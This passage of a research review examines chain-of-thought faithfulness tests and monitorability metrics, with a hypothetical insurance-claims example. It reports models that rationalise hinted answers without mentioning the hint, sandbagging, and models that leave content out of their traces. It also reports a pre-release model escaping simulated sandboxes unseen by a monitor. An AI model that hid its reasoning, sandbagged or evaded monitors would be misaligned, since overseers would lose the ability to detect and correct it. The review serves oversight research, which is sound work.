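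Missed acknowledgements matter most, because they put faithful traces into the group that the study tested with filler and unlearning. In the hand-labelled sample, they made up 11 of the 86 traces that the judge called unfaithful (about 13%). GPT-4o was more accurate overall but missed 12 acknowledgements. When the researchers repeated the filler and unlearning tests using only traces that contained no words from the hint, the results fell slightly in a few settings and otherwise stayed much the same. The judge is therefore unreliable for measuring how often models acknowledge hints, but its errors probably don't explain why the tests disagree.

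### Whether such a trace explains the answer

Barez and colleagues object to treating a trace as an explanation without further checks. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% relied on traces as accounts of a model's internal computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. In response to the results above, they accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of it is dangerous.

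The two papers agree on much. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* does not claim that all traces are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete trace offers partial transparency if its steps affect the answer.

They disagree about traces that argue for a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues call these traces actively misleading and describe a trigonometry problem whose prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The model's written derivation used the value 0.8 to reach 4, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8.

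An indirect effect doesn't settle this disagreement. If the model invented the 0.8 to justify 4 and then took its answer from the derivation, the trace would have a large causal effect on the answer but would still mislead a reader about why the model chose 4. The mediation results are good evidence that such traces play some part in producing the answer. They don't show that the traces disclose the critical causes, as Barez and colleagues require of an explanation, and the "electrical path" example suggests that some do not.

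### Whether improving one score improves another

To see how the tests relate, Sun and colleagues trained models to do better on one test and measured the effect on the others. Training on a trace edit improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 combinations (83%) of edit, model, dataset and training method. Training on the unlearning score improved trace-based scores, including CC-SHAP, in 47 of 55 cases (85%). The two directions are nearly equal by this count, although Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target.

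The size of the improvements further supports Sun and colleagues' conclusion. Training on filler improved the unlearning score about 80% as much as training directly on that score did. Training on early answering improved it only 23% as much on LogiQA. They also report that about 95% of traces that passed the unlearning test were faithful by trace-based measures. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all traces passed those measures.

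Trace edits were less consistent with one another. Training on one edit improved the score for another in 96 of 144 cases. Training on added mistakes lowered the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases. A model scores well on added mistakes if its answer changes, and on rewording if its answer stays the same, so training that makes a model more sensitive to any change in its trace could improve the first score and worsen the second.

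Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, compared trace edits across eight languages, using four models and 1,347 multiple-choice questions. They scored each edit by the fall in the original answer's probability, the fall in its log-probability, and whether the answer changed. For each edit, every pair of these scores had a correlation of at least 0.67.

The choice of edit affected the results more. On questions that mainly test knowledge, models relied more on their traces in languages with less training text when the edit was filler, added mistakes or rewording. The trend was not significant with early answering, and on reasoning questions early answering showed the reverse trend. Resck and colleagues could not explain the difference by the length of the traces.

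Studies can also use the same name for different tests, as with the rewording test used by Resck and colleagues. Their rewording often changed the meaning of the trace, and it changed the answer twice as often as deliberate mistakes did. They therefore counted a changed answer as a sign that the model relied on the trace, whereas Lanham and colleagues had counted it against faithfulness.

The language results illustrate how reliance varies with what a model already knows. On knowledge questions, a one-word mistake shifted the answer's probability for 4% of items in English and 35% in Yoruba. But the models gave valid responses to only 35% of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97% of the English ones, so some of the difference may come from which responses were usable.

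### Three classifiers and the same traces

Hint tests can disagree even when everyone uses the same traces. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the 10,276 influenced answers from the study of 12 open-weight models:

- **Keyword search:** looks for phrases such as "the professor suggested", and found acknowledgements in 74.4% of traces.
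- **Keywords plus a panel:** has three language models vote on traces that the search did not flag, and found acknowledgements in 82.6%.
- **Claude Sonnet 4:** judges whether the trace presents the hint as a reason for the answer, and found acknowledgements in 69.7%.

The disagreement was greatest for the professor hint. The panel method counted 97.3% of traces with this hint as acknowledging it, while Claude counted 53.9%. Only the panel method found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and only Claude found one in 2 cases. Young gives an example of a trace that mentions the professor's choice of B, then says that careful analysis also leads to B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude does not, because the trace presents the analysis as the reason for the answer.

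Young measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the professor hint, the classifiers agreed on 56.5% of traces. Chance alone would produce 53.7% agreement, given how often each classifier found an acknowledgement. Kappa is therefore (56.5 − 53.7) / (100 − 53.7), or 0.06, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was highest for the grader hint, at 0.42.

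The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the panel method and seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. Most of the difference for the professor hint seems to come from different standards for what counts as an acknowledgement. Ordinary mistakes may account for some of the rest. For example, Claude generously read the phrase "expected format" as a reference to hidden metadata. Without human labels, we can't tell how many such judgements were wrong.

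### Testing the tests

These comparisons show that tests disagree, but not which one is right. To find out, researchers need cases where they already know which explanation is faithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create such cases by changing what a model treats as true, a method they call Causal Diagnosticity.

Suppose they edit one copy of a model so that it treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another so that it treats London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both answer "no". The explanation that Berlin is the capital is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good test, applied to the Berlin copy, should give the Berlin explanation a higher score than the London one. The diagnosticity of a test F over a set of N pairs is:

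D(F) = (1/N) × Σ 1[F(faithful explanation) > F(unfaithful explanation)]

If a test ranks 140 of 200 pairs correctly, its diagnosticity is 0.70. Random scores would give about 0.50.

The benchmark has four tasks. In one, the model counts how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. A copy of the model edited to class countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture still answers 2, but for different reasons. The other tasks cover simple facts, analogies and reasoning that combines several facts. In an early version of the paper, all seven tests often failed to beat random scoring. In the published version, Zaman and Srivastava report that results varied by task and model, and that the filler test performed best overall. Continuous scores were generally better than yes-or-no scores, though they could be sensitive to noise.

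The formula may explain part of that advantage, because it counts a tied pair as a failure. Two explanations tie whenever a yes-or-no test gives the same result for both, but they rarely tie on continuous scores.

Filler's success is also less informative than it looks. Its continuous score is the answer's probability with the explanation minus its probability with filler. If both explanations are scored against the same filler, the second probability cancels out, and the test ranks them only by how probable each makes the answer. Its success shows that it can identify an explanation that fits the model's altered knowledge, but not that it can detect whether a model relied on a trace it wrote itself.

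In the benchmark's main experiments, the researchers changed the models' knowledge through the prompt and wrote explanations to match the changes. So they know which explanation fits the altered fact, but they do not observe the model using it. A stricter benchmark would need models whose use of their own traces is known, such as the small arithmetic transformers that learned either to follow or to skip a step.

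### Different questions and measurement error

Two causal tests can disagree because they measure different things or because at least one of them is inaccurate. Only the first kind of disagreement would remain if both tests worked perfectly.

| Disagreement | Would it remain with perfect tests? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test and filler | Yes | A trace can affect the answer without disclosing the hint |
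| Filler and unlearning | Yes | Filler removes the text, while unlearning removes stored knowledge |
| Added mistakes and rewording | Yes, if rewording keeps the meaning | One tests whether content matters and the other whether wording matters |
| Classifiers of the same traces | Partly | They define acknowledgement differently, but also make mistakes |
| Editing and patching a step | Partly | They change different parts of the computation, and patches sometimes fail |
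| Edited and ordinary runs | No, if the aim is to describe ordinary runs | The edit can change how the model uses its trace |

A hint test and a filler test can give different results for the same trace and both be correct, so causal tests do not provide a single standard for judging agreement measures. But when two tests are meant to measure reliance on the same step, as editing and patching are, a disagreement is a reason to check the controls before drawing conclusions about the model.

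Disagreements between causal tests can be larger than the gap between agreement and a causal test. On the chemistry grading task, the share of answers that matched the rubric fell by about 6 points after an edit. Replacing one causal test with another changed the result by 11 points on the lookup questions, and controlling attention changed it by 52 points on the addition task. The models and tasks differ, so these figures cannot be used to correct the grading result, but they show that a 6-point gap could easily come from the choice of intervention.

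## What each kind of evidence supports about monitoring

An overseer who reads traces usually wants to catch a particular behaviour, such as cheating on a coding task or deferring to a biased hint. Researchers can measure how well a monitor does this without settling whether the traces are faithful. A trace's results on faithfulness tests don't determine whether a monitor can catch the behaviour by reading it.

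### Measuring monitorability

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, define monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a property of interest about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The property may be an influence on the answer (did a hint change it?), part of the process (did the model use a certain theorem?) or an outcome (did the model cheat?). Their score, g-mean², is the product of two rates:

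g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25 on average.

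Influences need an extra step, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint changed. Suppose a model chooses option B 20% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. At least 40 of every 60 hinted B answers must then be due to the hint. As *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) sets out, the score gives the monitor credit relative to this minimum share, R:

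R = (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.67

sensitivity = min(1, share of hinted B answers flagged / R)

If the monitor flags half of the hinted B answers, its sensitivity is 0.50 / 0.67 = 0.75. Its true negative rate is the geometric mean of the share of unaffected hinted runs it does not flag and the share of unhinted runs it does not flag. If those shares are 81% and 100%, the true negative rate is 0.90, and g-mean² is 0.75 × 0.90, or about 0.68.

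Because R is a minimum for the whole group, the monitor could get a perfect sensitivity score by flagging the wrong two-thirds of the B answers. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the related point that the score uses observed outcomes to estimate a counterfactual, which is whether the model would have given a particular answer without the hint.

Noise can also distort the score. Guan and colleagues take 30 samples of each question with the intervention and 30 without it. If the intervention does nothing, about half of the questions will still appear to show a positive effect by chance, and the score will penalize the monitor for missing an effect that does not exist. This happened in a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), where monitorability seemed to fall late in training because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples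 to decide which questions show a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. With this correction, too few questions qualified after about step 600 for them to report a score.

A monitor given all messages can score well without using the trace, so *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* compares monitors given only the trace, only the actions, or all messages. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) adds a check on whether the answer depends on the reasoning. It also treats monitorability as a property of the model alone, but every score depends on the monitor used, and a better one might score higher on the same traces.

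### Monitoring with incomplete traces

Guan and colleagues describe two ways a trace can be inadequate for monitoring. It may omit the relevant information, which is a failure of faithfulness, or it may include the information in a form the monitor cannot interpret.

OpenAI also argues that perfect monitoring does not require complete faithfulness. Suppose a model does a long multiplication and skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 because it knows the result. The trace leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that also knows the result can follow it. OpenAI therefore concentrates on monitorability. It considers full faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure.

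Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that faithfulness and monitorability can change separately. When they trained three models to reason more briefly, their measure of faithfulness, which is how much a trace helps to predict the model's other answers, fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Monitorability fell less. When the cue was a user's political or other preferences, g-mean² never fell by more than 0.08, even though some traces were 70% shorter. Acknowledging a cue takes only one sentence, so a short trace can still do it. But if a model answers inconsistently, no trace can make its other answers predictable.

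Monitorability fell under the heaviest compression. The tightest length limit cut g-mean² by more than 0.2 in all three models on medical questions that included a misleading remark about what colleagues or other doctors believe. In one model, g-mean² fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended on how far training had shortened a model's usual traces, not on their absolute length.

Incomplete traces can therefore still be worth reading. According to OpenAI, monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Korbak and colleagues accept that trace monitoring will miss some misbehaviour, and recommend using it alongside other safety methods. A monitor that catches half of the bad cases is useful if nothing else would have caught them, as long as nobody assumes it catches every case.

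### A monitor that fails and a monitor that succeeds

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa. They support this with two case studies on open-weight reasoning models.

In a study of models looking for security flaws in code, researchers found a direction in the activations of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that was associated with reporting a vulnerability. They replaced each activation's component along this direction with an average value. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The report of a vulnerability also disappeared from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained one.

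This is weak evidence of causal influence. The p-values were 0.051 and 0.034, without correction for multiple tests, and the researchers could compare verdicts in only 36 of the 59 cases. The experiment also did not show that the written analysis described the computation behind the verdict.

A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. It matched the human label for 42% of the DeepSeek model's analyses, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Across analyses from three models, it recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones.

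In one case, the model claimed that a null character, which marks the end of a piece of text, could make a program reserve too little memory for copying that text. The jury accepted the argument, but the functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same null character, so the program had reserved enough.

The jury scored low partly because the test cases were deliberately chosen to include more monitor errors than usual. On the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury scored 66% against a baseline of 53%, but the difference was not significant. A jury with models from three developers scored 71%, which was better than the baseline in an exploratory test. A second human expert with the same information agreed with the original labels moderately well (a kappa of 0.56, compared with about 0.15 for the jury). The material therefore contained usable information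 that the jury missed, so the jury's failure is not evidence that the traces were unfaithful.

The other study used a familiar hint, a Stanford professor's endorsement of a wrong answer. A monitor had to identify the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer, and it was right on all 22. But the monitor also had the correct answer to each question. The model gave the hinted answer in every changed case and the correct answer in every other case, so a rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. The test therefore did not show that the trace helped the monitor.

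Li, Ma and colleagues also ran seven patching tests to see whether activations from runs without the hint restored the correct answer more in the changed cases than in matched controls. Only a broad scan of layers and positions found such a difference, and that difference disappeared when they tested the selected sites on other cases. About 73% of the selected traces mentioned the professor, but without a working intervention they could not check whether the hint had acted as the traces described. The mechanism may be spread across the model, or the patching methods may have been too limited to find it.

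### Monitors that have the answer

A monitor that is given the correct answer may do little more than measure agreement with it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from three frontier models. They determined whether each answer was right and which step, if any, contained the first error. They then asked eight models to find errors, with and without the correct answer. One of the eight, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions.

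Giving the monitors the answer raised their average balanced accuracy (the mean of the true positive and true negative rates) from 0.64 to 0.80. They caught errors about 30 percentage points more often in solutions with a wrong answer, but did no better, and possibly slightly worse, on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step. The latter cases matter most for oversight because they resemble cheating that produces an acceptable result.

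Yeadon and colleagues then kept the solutions the same and changed the supposedly correct answer. When that answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often. When it contradicted a sound solution, they flagged the solution 58 points more often, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases they marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as faulty. So even a monitor that names a faulty step may be responding only to a mismatch between the solution's answer and the supposedly correct one.

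### Helpful traces that are not valid derivations

A trace can also help a model reach the right answer without being a valid argument for it. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues studied this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) using iGSM, a set of computer-generated school maths problems for which a program can check every step.

In one problem, the number of organs in each manatee is the number of salivary glands plus the number of ilea (part of the intestine). Each manatee has 21 salivary glands, and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. A trace that used the number of manatees instead of the number of glands would get the right total, but the checker would reject it for using the wrong quantity.

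The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on correct traces for problems of up to 15 operations. On problems of that size, right answers nearly always came with valid traces. On the hardest test problems, which had 23 operations, 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid traces. More than half of these traces had correct syntax and arithmetic, and failed only because they used the wrong quantities. The models had no incentive to hide anything, so traces may become less reliable simply because a task is harder than those in training.

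Other models learned from damaged traces.

| Training traces | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| Correct, with 10% of tokens shuffled | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| Taken from unrelated problems | 81.7% | 17.4% |

Models trained on shuffled or unrelated traces never produced a valid trace. Those trained on unrelated traces did well mainly on short problems, which they could probably solve without a useful trace. On the hardest problems, they scored little better than the 15% they would get by always answering 0. The shuffled traces therefore probably helped with the hardest problems, even though none was valid.

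However, Puduppully and colleagues did not remove or edit the traces to test whether the answers depended on them, and they say their experiments do not measure faithfulness. A trace that fails a formal check may still be informative, since a reader can often follow a sentence with a few words out of order.

### When a task requires written reasoning

Korbak and colleagues give a general argument for expecting traces to reveal the most complex misbehaviour. A plan with enough sequential steps has to pass through the written text, where a monitor may find it. Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

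Emmons and colleagues attribute earlier monitoring failures to tasks that the model could do without a trace, where the trace may only have justified an answer the model had already reached. They argue that monitoring becomes much more reliable when the model needs the trace. This argument holds only if the misbehaviour itself requires written reasoning, the monitor can understand the text, and training has not pushed the model to make its traces look innocent.

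Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show why a task's need for a trace does not guarantee that monitoring will work. They distinguish four levels of necessity and illustrate them with a monitor meant to detect whether a patient's age affected a diagnosis.

| Level | What needs the trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model can make the diagnosis without a trace |
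| 1 | The answer | The model must first convert laboratory values, but can take age into account at the end |
| 2 | The influence that the monitor is looking for | Age shapes the necessary reasoning and cannot be taken into account separately |
| 3 | Several consecutive steps devoted mainly to that influence | The model has to reason at length about age |

They looked for monitoring failures in cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a trace. In one task, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid diagnoses using 22 facts about each patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of its correct answers, and a record entry about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never presented either fact as a reason.

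The influence also seems to have worked mainly through the trace. The researchers took traces written without one of these facts and added the fact to the prompt at the point where the model had settled on its answer. Adding it there had only 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so at least some of these failures reached Level 2. As with the unmentioned hints that changed a trace's argument, a model can depend on its trace even when the trace omits something that shaped it.

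The study covered harmless influences in models with up to 31 billion parameters. It also assumed that any fact with a large enough average effect was important enough to mention in the trace. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become monitorable at Level 3 if the influence requires enough consecutive steps, which would fit the near-perfect results of Emmons and colleagues. The argument from necessity is therefore more convincing for an elaborate plan than for a slight bias that affects many steps.

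### Six claims and the evidence for them

Suppose an insurer uses an open-weight model to review storm damage claims. The model writes a trace that estimates the damage, then recommends paying or refusing. Some files contain a note saying that a manager expects a refusal, and the insurer wants to know when the note influences the recommendation. It runs the following tests (the results are hypothetical).

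| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare the trace with the recommendation | They match in 98% of files |
| Edit the damage estimate to imply the opposite recommendation | The recommendation flips to the target in 86% of files, compared with 3% after a harmless rewording |
| Check traces where the note changed the recommendation | 55% mention the note |
| Use a monitor that reads the file, the trace and the recommendation | It catches 48% of swayed recommendations and wrongly flags 4% of others |
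| Use the same monitor without the trace | It catches 12% of swayed recommendations and wrongly flags 4% of others |

**"The trace is coherent."** The 98% match partly supports this claim. It shows that the trace and the recommendation usually agree, but not that the steps in between make sense. Someone would also need to check how each step follows from the file, and not just the arithmetic, which was correct in most of the invalid maths traces. Trace edits and patching can't test coherence, because a model can depend on an incoherent trace.

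**"The answer depends on the trace."** The match adds little support, because a model that ignored its trace could also produce it. The edits are much stronger evidence, because the recommendation usually followed the new estimate and seldom changed after a rewording. They show that the text can control the recommendation. To find out whether the original text controlled it, the insurer should also remove or shorten traces and check whether the recommendation changes. Patching activations at the trace's tokens could support the same conclusion, and might work better if the model discounts text that appears altered.

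The claim **"this step's content was used"** needs an intervention on the damage estimate itself, with a known target. An edit or a patch that merely made the recommendation less predictable would not be enough. If editing and patching the estimate both flip the recommendation to the target, the evidence is stronger than from either alone. It remains uncertain whether the model uses the estimate in the same way without intervention, and resampling the step can help with that. Unlearning would support only the related claim that the model relies on stored knowledge that the step also states.

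**"The trace names every important influence."** The insurer already has evidence against this claim, since 45% of the traces omit a note that changed the recommendation. The successful edits don't contradict that finding, because the note could have changed the recommendation by affecting the damage estimate. Patching can test an influence only after someone suspects it. No set of tests can show that a trace names every important influence, only that it names the ones researchers tried.

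**"A monitor will catch this behaviour."** Only a test of the monitor on files that played no part in its design can support this claim. Here g-mean² is 0.48 × 0.96 = 0.46 with the trace and 0.12 × 0.96 = 0.12 without it, so the trace helps considerably. (The insurer could calculate these rates directly if the model always gives the same recommendation for the same file.) Agreement measures and causal tests cannot replace this result, but they can help to explain it. If the trace mentioned the note in every case the monitor caught, then 45 of every 52 missed cases had a trace that omitted the note, and better traces would help with those. In the other 7, the trace mentioned the note but the monitor misjudged it, so a better monitor would help.

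A clean trace makes it less likely that the note swayed a recommendation, but does not rule it out. How much less likely depends on how much the monitor misses and how common the problem is. If the note sways 100 of every 1,000 recommendations, the monitor misses 52 of these and correctly passes 864 of the other 900. Of the 916 recommendations it does not flag, 52 are swayed, so a clean trace lowers the chance from 10% to 5.7%. It is not evidence about any other problem. Agreement and causal tests would not change the 5.7% figure, but evidence that the behaviour needs several steps of written reasoning would make a clean trace more reassuring.

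### Stating what the evidence supports

Li, Ma and colleagues propose that researchers attach a "licensing statement" to any claim about oversight. The statement names the property claimed, the models and cases tested, and the material examined (which may be internal activations, the raw trace, a summary of the trace or an explanation written for users). It also lists each link the claim needs in the chain from model to trace to output to monitor, and marks each one as supported, unsupported or assumed.

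A conclusion is licensed if the evidence supports every link it needs, conditionally licensed if some links are only assumed but none is unsupported, and not licensed if any link is unsupported. Li, Ma and colleagues apply this to a university that wants to audit a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. Their own results would license using a monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

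The insurer's statement might look like this, if its caseworkers read automatic summaries and not the traces themselves:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Detect recommendations that a manager's note has swayed, and explain recommendations to staff and customers |
| Properties | Monitorability for the first aim, and faithfulness for the second |
| Scope | One model, and storm-damage claims similar to those tested |
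| Material examined | Raw traces and recommendations |
| Model → trace | **Unsupported.** 45% of the relevant traces omit the note |
| Trace → recommendation | **Supported.** Edits to the damage estimate flip 86% of recommendations to the target, compared with 3% for rewording |
| Trace and recommendation → monitor | **Supported.** g-mean² is 0.46 with the trace and 0.12 without it |
| Trace → summary | **Assumed.** The insurer could test this by comparing damage estimates in the two texts |
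| Licensed | Using the monitor to select similar claims for human review |
| Conditionally licensed | Telling caseworkers that the recommendation responds to the damage estimate in the summary |
| Not licensed | Telling customers that the trace gives all the reasons for the recommendation |

The format makes it harder to use a good result for one link as evidence for another, but its three labels don't show how strong the evidence is. "Unsupported" covers both the insurer's clear failure and the tutoring study's inconclusive patching results. "Supported" depends on the baseline, and the tutoring example applies it to the monitor that did no better than a rule based on the answer alone. Readers need the figures and the baseline comparison as well as the label.

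Li, Ma and colleagues do not dispute that imperfect traces can be useful, and they expect stronger models to make better monitors. They add that once a monitor may be better than human experts, agreement with human labels can no longer show how good it is. Researchers would then need another way to check the monitor's judgments, such as running a reported exploit to see whether it works.

### Monitorability at the end of 2026

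*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expected. The technical report accompanies AISI's December post and draws on pre-release tests of frontier models.

As models become able to do more without writing, they need a trace for fewer tasks, so the argument from necessity applies less widely. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate the problems' difficulty for people, not the models' speed.

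AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the finding applies only to explicit instructions, and that AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

In another experiment, AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor saw their actions but not their traces. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so these escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI did not test in this experiment whether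 a monitor with access to the traces would have caught the escapes this one missed.

OpenAI's own tests also found that GPT-6 Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post predicts that traces will probably never again be as easy to monitor as they are now.

Training might reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models to keep as much information about their output as possible in their traces. This substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, for example through training to write shorter traces. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models that had not lost it, on three safety benchmarks. Hase and Potts trained models with a similar aim, but their gains on one kind of altered question did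 not carry over to another. A developer who uses such training would therefore still need to test the monitor on each behaviour it should catch.
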